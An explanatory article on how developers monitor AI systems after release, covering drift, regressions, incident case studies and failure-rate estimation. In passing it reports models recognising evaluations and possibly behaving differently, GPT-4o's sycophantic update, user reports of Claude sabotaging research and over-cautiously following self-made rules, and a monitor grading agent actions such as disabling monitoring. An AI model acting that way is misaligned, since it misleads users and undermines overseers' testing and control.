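# How developers monitor AI systems after release and share real-world data

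## What monitoring after release means

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once it is in real use. A company that runs a chatbot may count how often the service fails, check a sample of answers for mistakes, or look for customers who use it to write malware. A hospital may compare an image-reading system's findings with the diagnoses its doctors later confirm. In both cases, the aim is to learn whether the system works in practice as people expected at release.

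At least three parties take part. The developer builds a model or system and releases it, the deployer puts it to use in a product or a workplace, and the user types the question. One company can fill several of these roles. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application. People who use Duolingo Max, on the other hand, reach OpenAI's GPT-4 through a language-learning firm. Sometimes a separate host runs the model on its servers, as Microsoft does for a model by the French developer Mistral. The way these roles are divided determines what each party can see.

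### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer's website has an assistant built on another company's language model (a program that produces text in response to text). A customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer's application looks up her policy and sends her question along with the relevant pages, some standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as a search of the claims database. This bundle, called the prompt, reaches the model developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model may reason for a while and request a search, which the application runs. The model then writes an answer, and the application displays it. The customer either files a claim or pays for the repair herself.

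The insurer can record nearly all of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a shared standard for recording how software runs, lists the fields for each model call: the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), the type of any error, and an identifier for the conversation if there is one. A deployer must choose to record messages, instructions and tool definitions, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. So an insurer that keeps the defaults would know that a conversation took place and how long it ran, but not what the assistant told her about the pipe.

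Even an insurer that stores everything it receives may not see the model's full reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for its customers, the company does not pass on the raw reasoning. The deployer gets a count of the reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary. If the model misread the policy and reached the right answer by luck, the insurer may never find out.

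The developer receives the whole prompt, including the policy pages. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and responses in logs (records of interactions) for detecting abuse, along with the labels that automatic classifiers attach to them. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Some of OpenAI's customers get approval to keep their content out of the logs. But the developer does not know who the insurer's customer is unless the prompt includes her name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that deployers send a "safety identifier" with each request, a string unique to each user that the deployer makes by scrambling a username or email address. If a deployer leaves it out, everyone who uses the insurer's assistant may look like one account. The developer also does not learn whether the insurer paid the claim. That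 outcome is the ground truth, the fact against which one would judge the answer, and the insurer records it weeks later in its own files.

Many deployers rent models through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from various developers. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS may keep prompts and outputs for some models, and the developer does not receive them. For a few models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, because the developer makes human review a condition of access but cannot do the review itself. If the insurer instead downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on its own machines, neither the developer nor a cloud company receives any data. Stein and colleagues expect usage data to be hard to collect at scale where many small organisations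 host models this way.

### A definition and its neighbours

Some definitions of monitoring are broader than others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as any measurement, possibly continuous, made once a system is at least partly in operation. The report excludes measurements of the wider world, such as how many firms have adopted AI. Stein and colleagues include these, along with effects on society. The narrower definition suits developers better, because a national employment figure reveals very little about whether a particular system works.

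Taken literally, the word "any" in that definition covers a single test on the day after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring more narrowly, as collecting and analysing data from a running system to determine whether it *continues* to operate as expected. This requires an earlier state or a stated expectation to compare with. Most of what developers do satisfies both definitions, so the difference matters only in unusual cases.

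In testing before release, the tester chooses the questions and usually knows the right answers, whereas in monitoring the users choose the questions and the right answers arrive late or not at all. The first reason Rao and colleagues give for not relying on testing alone is that a model can respond differently to the same input. An assistant that passed the burst-pipe question in the laboratory may fail it later, even if nothing has changed. This alone would not make monitoring necessary, because a tester can ask the same question a thousand times before release and measure how much the answers vary.

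The variety of real use is a harder problem, because testers cannot sample requests that nobody has made yet. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for the most advanced systems, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the other software around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. Conditions can also change after testing. For example, the insurer may rewrite its policies, or the program that fetches them may start to return the wrong page. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

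Auditing is closer to monitoring. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes an AI audit as an outside evaluation done without direct access to the system, often to check whether it meets some standard. Most audits happen once. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots respond to questions about conspiracy theories, acknowledges that its results are a single snapshot and that newer versions of several of the chatbots had already come out. Roughly, an audit checks a system against a standard at one point in time, while monitoring follows it over time. But participants in NIST's workshops asked how the two differ, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

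An incident report can describe in depth a harm or near miss that somebody noticed, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. Ten wrong answers about burst pipes would be far more alarming among a hundred conversations than among ten million. Chance also partly determines which cases come to light, and one workshop participant complained that the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues still treat incident tracking as one method of monitoring, which seems right as long as nobody treats the number of reports as a failure rate. Stein and colleagues want to link incident data to usage data so that an investigator could start from the harm and trace it back to what the system did.

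### Where the practice came from

Engineers monitored software long before language models existed. According to Rao and colleagues, the field was converging by 2008 on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into every stage of writing and running software. MLOps later did the same for machine learning, and firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

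The older tools measure how fast a service replies, how often it is available, how much traffic it handles and how many requests end in errors. These measurements still matter, but they miss the characteristic fault of an AI system. Naveed and colleagues explain that such a system can stay up and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses declines. If the insurer's assistant began telling every customer that her pipes were covered, whether or not they were, the older tools would still show fast replies and no errors.

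Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, 37 of them academic and the rest from practitioners and vendors. They divide a working system into layers: data preparation, the model, the planning and tool use of agents, the servers, and the business process where people act on the output. No source covered the entire system, just as no single party saw all of the burst-pipe request. There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. Buyers of monitoring products today therefore rely largely on vendors' own claims, especially for generative AI, where most of the sources are from vendors or otherwise informal.

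### NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues tried to organize this scattered field in a report that NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also read 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and workshops into themes. The team derived six categories of monitoring from these themes. The examples in the right-hand column apply the categories to the insurer's assistant.

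| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The share of answers about coverage that match what claims staff later decide |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Minutes of downtime per month |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether outputs are clear and of high quality | How often customers act on a wrong answer without checking it |
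| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick the assistant into revealing someone else's policy |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and policies | Whether the insurer's use stays within the model developer's rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects that reach many people | Whether customers with poor English give up valid claims more often |

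Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a wrong answer that a customer believes belongs in at least two rows. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, while security received more attention in the literature. The team takes this as a sign that researchers may have neglected human factors.

Most of the report describes difficulties with monitoring. Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring methods. They lacked correct answers to check outputs against, and their logs were spread across many machines. Human review costs money, qualified staff are hard to hire, and competition rewards firms that release quickly. This account is based on notes of what people said and excerpts from papers, so it is good evidence that practitioners face these obstacles but poor evidence of which one does the most damage.

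One gap follows from the path of the request, which leaves the outcome with the insurer and the reasoning with the developer. Workshop participants could not say what the two should share, or when. Rao and colleagues call this an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Some participants did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said that firms lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The team also cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on their openness, for the claim that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer finds out and tells them. That claim is too strong for a developer that logs its own API traffic, but about right for one whose model runs on a customer's machines.

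### The researcher with a weekly list of questions

A researcher with no connection to any AI company might ask a public chatbot the same forty questions every Monday for a year. It is unclear whether this fits the definition of monitoring.

Her work counts as monitoring under NIST's definition, since she measures a system in operation. It also fits the description of an audit, since she works from outside and sees no logs. Both terms apply because "audit" refers to her position and "monitoring" to following a live system over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* presents an existing example, AI Watchman, which repeatedly audits how language models handle social issues. In the summer of 2025, it confirmed changes that companies had announced and found others that they had not announced.

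Her main technical problem is to tell change from chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) deals with it neatly. The study collected scores from five chatbots, twice a day for 30 days, in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For one chatbot and one item, let $v(t,i)$ be the score on day $t$ in run $i$. The drift over a gap of $d$ days is then

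$$D(d) = \frac{1}{4\,(30-d)} \sum_{t,i,j} \left| v(t+d,\,i) - v(t,\,j) \right|$$

$D(d)$ is the average difference between two scores given $d$ days apart. There are $30-d$ such pairs of days, and each pair gives four comparisons because the study ran the test twice a day. For $d=0$, the study compares only the two runs from the same day, which gives the variation that occurs when no time has passed. A chatbot has drifted only to the extent that $D(d)$ exceeds $D(0)$. In the study, waiting a month changed a judgment less than switching to another chatbot did. Researchers should ask every question at least twice on the same day, because otherwise they cannot distinguish the effect of an update from random variation.

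She should also use the same website or app as everyone else. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found that behaviour depends on the combination of model and interface, so answers obtained through the API may differ from those the public gets. When an answer changes, she can only guess at the cause. The company may have updated the model or routed her question to a different one, or the chatbot may have found a new web page. The developer can check the cause much more easily because it knows which model version answered and when it changed the software.

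She cannot collect other people's conversations by asking her own forty questions. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that much of the data on real use belongs to the companies that run the chatbots, apart from transcripts that users publish or donate. She can establish that the answer to her twelfth question changed in March, which the developer may well not have noticed. But she cannot work out how many people ask that question or what they do with the answer.

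## How a released system's performance changes, and how developers notice

Suppose the insurer's assistant answered 88% of coverage questions correctly in March and 77.5% in April. Four kinds of change could explain the fall. Customers may have started to ask different questions. The right answers may have changed, perhaps because a court reinterpreted a clause in the policy. The model's developer may have released a new version. Or the software that runs the model may have a fault. Each cause has its own remedy, and often a different party has to apply it, so the insurer needs to find out why the accuracy fell.

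### Drift and regression

A standard equation separates a change in the questions from a change in the right answers. Let $x$ be an input, here the whole prompt, and let $y$ be the right answer. Then

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is to be the right one for that input. Engineers call it drift when a change in either one alters performance. A hard winter that brings more questions about burst pipes changes $P(x)$. A court ruling that makes insurers pay for slow leaks changes $P(y \mid x)$, because the same question now has a different right answer.

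The model enters as a function $f$ that turns an input into an output. If each input gets one output, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x P(x)\,P(y = f(x) \mid x)$$

A new model version changes $f$. A fault in the serving software also changes $f$, even if the model's parameters stay the same, because users receive the output of the whole system. A regression is a loss of quality caused by the developer's own change to the model or its software.

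Whether a change counts as drift in the inputs or drift in the correct answers depends on what the application sends to the model. If the application attaches the current policy pages to each question, a rewritten policy changes the input, and the model can read the new rule. If it still attaches last year's pages, the prompt looks the same but the right answer has changed.

The fall from 88% to 77.5% needs no change in the model at all. Suppose the model is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. When 80% of the questions are easy, its accuracy is

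$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

When the mix moves to half and half, it is

$$0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

The 10.5-point drop is the 30% of traffic that moved from easy to hard, multiplied by the 35-point performance gap between the two. If the model had handled both kinds equally well, the shift would not have caused a drop.

A change in the mix of questions can also hide a regression. Say an update lowers accuracy to 92% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, just as the share of easy questions rises to 95%. Overall accuracy goes up to 89.9%, although the model has become worse at both. Developers usually guard against this by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of question, or by recomputing the total with the old mix, which here gives 83.6%. Both methods require sorting questions into sensible kinds, which is much harder for a general chatbot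 than for an insurance assistant.

### Late and missing answers

All of these calculations depend on knowing the right answers. Some tasks can be checked quickly, such as writing a program, which can be run against tests. The insurer has to wait weeks for its claims staff to provide the right answers, and by then a faulty update may have reached every customer.

Developers never learn the right answer to some requests. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy does not cover the pipe, she may never file a claim for anyone to rule on. The claims records would then contain the assistant's over-generous mistakes but few of its over-strict ones. An update that made the assistant too strict could therefore appear to improve it. For other requests, no later event could settle which answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job, for example, will not find out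 what would have happened had they chosen differently.

A developer can partly make up for the delay with older data. If it knows from past cases how accurate the system is on each kind of question, it can apply those figures to this week's mix. In this example, it would have predicted the 77.5% before any new claim was settled. But the prediction assumes that the model and the right answers have stayed the same, which is part of what the developer wants to check. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among practitioners' unsolved problems. Until outcomes are known, developers rely on faster, indirect signals.

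### What the faster signals miss

The simplest way for a developer to notice a change is to repeat a test with the same questions and answer key each time. A change in the score beyond random variation suggests that the model or the serving software has changed. Because the test is fixed, it cannot reveal that customers now ask about something else or that the answer key is out of date. It also covers only the behaviour its designers thought to include. The results can also mislead if a model recognises the test. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, often suspects that it is being evaluated, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. A new version that recognised the test more often than the old one could score better without behaving better for users.

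Developers can also compare this week's inputs with those of a reference week, by topic, length or language. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so they can do it the same day. The comparison detects only changes in the inputs, $P(x)$, so it would miss the court ruling. It also raises many false alarms, because real traffic is always changing. For example, a surge of questions in Spanish would lower overall performance only if the model is worse in Spanish.

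In a staged release, the developer sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the early group a canary. Starting small limits the damage from an obvious fault, but a small group produces few unusual cases in a short time. A fault that depends on heavy load, one type of hardware or a very long session may appear only after the full release.

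An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. Both groups come from the same population in the same weeks, so drift affects them equally and any difference beyond chance comes from the version. No other signal separates regression from drift as cleanly. Its weakness is what companies compare, typically the ratings and usage figures they have at hand. A test of a week or two also cannot capture an effect that builds up over months, and once everyone has the new version, there is no comparison group left.

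User ratings record whether people liked an answer, so the customer with the burst pipe would probably give a thumbs-up to a wrong "yes, you're covered". People's standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. The study kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

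The rise also appears when the study follows the same voter over time, so newcomers with higher standards cannot account for all of it. The data contain no prompt text, so people may have been asking harder questions, though the result holds after controlling for difficulty. In either case, a rising thumbs-down rate does not by itself show that a developer's model has declined. The developer can keep an old, unchanged model in use and compare the new ratings with the old model's ratings from the same month. In the Arena data, a correction based on other unchanged models cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

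Complaints can reveal problems that no test covers, because users describe whatever went wrong for them. They are also hard to interpret. In November 2026 several users accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging their work, particularly in AI research. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic denied any intent and blamed mistakes and over-caution, in which the model keeps following rules it formed itself during a long task. The company also confirmed that it had deliberately limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research abilities. Complaints from a single weekend could therefore concern errors, an unwanted habit or an intended restriction. Some users had asked Claude to explain itself, but Drew Breunig, a company founder, noted that a model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even when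 its decision was right.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same questions. Because the questions stayed fixed, any large difference in the answers had to come from the new versions.

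The best-known test in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called nearly every number composite. Without the request to think step by step, the March and June versions of GPT-4 scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage came from writing out its steps when asked.

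Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost a capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers repeat often, affects which of those capabilities the model displays. The original version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors, and testing only primes had made a change in the model's usual guess look like a collapse in its ability.

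The 84% and 51% come from the revised study, which includes composite numbers, so the reply does not fully refute them. The choice of composites probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could recognise at least some of these easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The size of GPT-4's regression depends on the mix of easy and hard numbers, just as the insurer's accuracy depended on its mix of questions.

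In the programming test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent each response straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's responses that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the judge from running it. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June responses passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but software that needed bare code from it would have stopped working.

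Narayanan and Kapoor concede that users of such software will find little comfort in knowing that the model kept its underlying capability. For monitoring, this point matters more than the dispute about primes. A deployer needs to test the model with its own prompts and software, because a general test of ability could show an improvement even when a model update has broken the deployer's product.

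A small change in average accuracy can also hide a larger change in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Random variation often explains only a small part of such differences. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

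### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chen and colleagues could only observe OpenAI's models from outside. Two years later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how a bad update had passed the company's checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

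The model had done well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. It weighed the testers' impressions against the test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

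The A/B test offered so little protection because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward in training. A model trained to earn those ratings would naturally do well when OpenAI used the same kind of rating to decide whether to release it. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

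Monitoring after release worked much faster than the tests before it. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April judged that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who noticed a change had little information to explain it.

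OpenAI took much longer to notice a less serious fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the habit developed gradually, without a collapse in any test score. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the two words in an analysis of ChatGPT's verbal habits, which showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common.

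The goblin mentions came from a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. Separating the responses by personality exposed this contrast, which an average over all responses would have diluted. Developers who compare each release only with the previous one can also miss a habit that grows a little each time, which is a reason to keep an older version as a fixed point of comparison.

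### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time and made some responses from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software and hardware configuration used to serve the models and did not involve a new model.

The longest-lasting fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to machines set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The share was lower for customers who reached the model through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below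 0.0004% on Google's service.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The rate per request could still be low, because each person sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the rate varied, and the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a bad experience for a whole session while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

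The other two faults began in late August and affected how the system picks each token. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Separately, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects among the most likely tokens and removed an older workaround that it believed was no longer needed. This exposed a bug that the workaround had masked in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug caused a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens to sometimes return completely wrong results. Whether it appeared depended on factors such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on.

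Anthropic had run standard tests, spot checks and canary releases, but none of them caught the faults in time. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer to a test question may still be right. It also admits to relying too much on noisy tests. Suppose a misrouted request fails 20 percentage points more often than a normal one. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower overall success by 0.16 points, while on a test of 1,000 questions with a score near 88%, chance alone typically moves the result by about one point. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the loss would have been 3.2 points. Such a test might well detect that, but only if its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

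Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis, because engineers needed the faulty conversations to find or reproduce the bugs. The rules limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The postmortem does not estimate how much of the delay this caused. A fault that comes and goes with server conditions would have been hard to reproduce anyway. Engineers also failed to connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change, though they could have done so without access to conversations. Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September,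 more than two weeks after the faulty code went out.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 again concerns Claude Code, but this time the model and its servers were working normally. Anthropic's April report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. The API was unaffected, so outside researchers who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

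On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it acts, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Those measurements may well have been accurate, but users disagreed with the trade-off. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April.

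A change on 26 March introduced a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The faulty code passed human and automated review, several layers of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most tests presumably did not involve returning to a session after an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

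Six days later Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. A single poor result among many tests can be due to chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. Anthropic still withdrew the instruction on 20 April, which was sensible because shortening the prompt has little downside.

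These changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a vague general decline, as in 2025. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. The tests it had promised after the 2025 bugs mainly targeted the servers, while these faults were in the program that runs on top of them. Anthropic now says it will have more of its staff use the exact version customers have, test every change to the standing instructions on each model, and put changes that might reduce quality through a trial period and a gradual release.

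Besides leaving users with bad code, the delay damaged some users' trust in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. One user quoted in the article appreciated the explanation but still did not completely trust it. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because people sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Users have less reason to send such reports if they believe the company ignores them.

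## Estimating how often a model fails in real use

Anthropic learned from complaints that something was wrong with Claude Code, but complaints aren't enough to work out how many sessions went wrong. To estimate a failure rate, a developer draws a random sample of real responses, decides which are bad, corrects for mistakes in those decisions and calculates how far off the result could be by chance. This is fairly easy when 5% of responses are bad, but many failures developers track occur fewer than 50 times in 100,000 responses. At that rate, a small error in any step can make the estimate badly wrong.

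### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection. Conversations that users disliked or that a filter flagged are a good place to look for failures, but the failure rate among them may be many times the rate in ordinary traffic.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 0.003% of responses, or three in every 100,000. The chance that a random sample of 100,000 contains at least one such answer is

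$$1-(1-0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

A developer that checks 100,000 random responses and finds no dangerous answers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.003%. It can't conclude that the rate is zero. For a service that sends a billion responses a day, a rate of 0.003% would mean 30,000 dangerous answers daily.

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than finding a single failure. If a sample of 100,000 responses contains ten bad ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 100,000. If next month's sample contains twenty, the rate appears to have doubled, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the true rate had not changed. These figures also assume that the failures are independent. If seven of the ten came from one long conversation, the developer knows much less about the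 rate than if all ten had occurred separately.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Developers can't read 100,000 responses by hand every week, so they use a grader, an AI model instructed to label another model's outputs. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 responses are bad, and the grader catches 90% of bad responses but wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It flags 9 bad responses and about 100 of the 99,990 good ones. Only 9 of its 109 flags, or about 8%, are correct, even though it mislabels only about one response in a thousand.

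A developer that counted all 109 flags as failures would overstate the failure rate elevenfold. It would also struggle to notice a change in that rate. If the true number of failures doubled from 10 to 20, the flags would rise only from 109 to about 118, which is within the normal variation between samples.

In principle one can correct for this. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of bad responses that the grader catches and $f$ the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The share of all responses that it flags is then

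$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $q = 0.00109$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.001$, this gives the correct rate of 10 in 100,000. But the correction is accurate only if $f$ is accurate. If the grader really flags 0.11% of good responses and the developer believes the figure is 0.10%, the developer will see about 119 flags per 100,000 responses and estimate 21 failures instead of 10. Measuring $f$ to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require checking roughly 100,000 responses by hand, which the grader was supposed to make unnecessary.

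Having people check the flagged responses takes far less work. Reviewers who read all 109 would find the 9 real failures, and dividing by 0.9, the share of failures the grader catches, gives an estimate of 10. This removes the false alarms from the estimate but still requires knowing what share of failures the grader misses. Missed failures are hard to find because they are among nearly 100,000 responses that nobody has read.

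Developers therefore test graders on transcripts they already know to be bad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports the company publishes with new models, gives results for the grader that monitors coding agents inside OpenAI. The grader rates severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as level 3, the grader gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it did so 69% of the time.

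With only 21 transcripts, even a grader that caught every one could have a true catch rate as low as 87%. If staff found the transcripts through the grader's own flags, the test would also overstate its catch rate, because it would leave out the failures the grader missed. In a more demanding check, OpenAI removed each type of failure from the grader's instructions in turn to see whether the grader would still recognise that type as something new. The grader rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3, and human reviewers mainly read levels 3 and 4. The company could therefore measure familiar failures fairly well while underestimating a new kind.

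A developer can also grade every exchange instead of a sample. Anthropic had a model read every human message in about 133 million exchanges between contractors and models whose bioweapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Grading everything removes sampling error but not the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of that many exchanges would raise 133,000 false alarms.

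### Forecasting a rate before release

All of these estimates need real traffic from the model being measured, so they arrive after users have encountered the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to get them earlier, by taking conversations that people had with the old model and seeing what the new one would have replied.

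OpenAI first takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, after software has removed names and other identifying details. It cuts off each conversation right after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.

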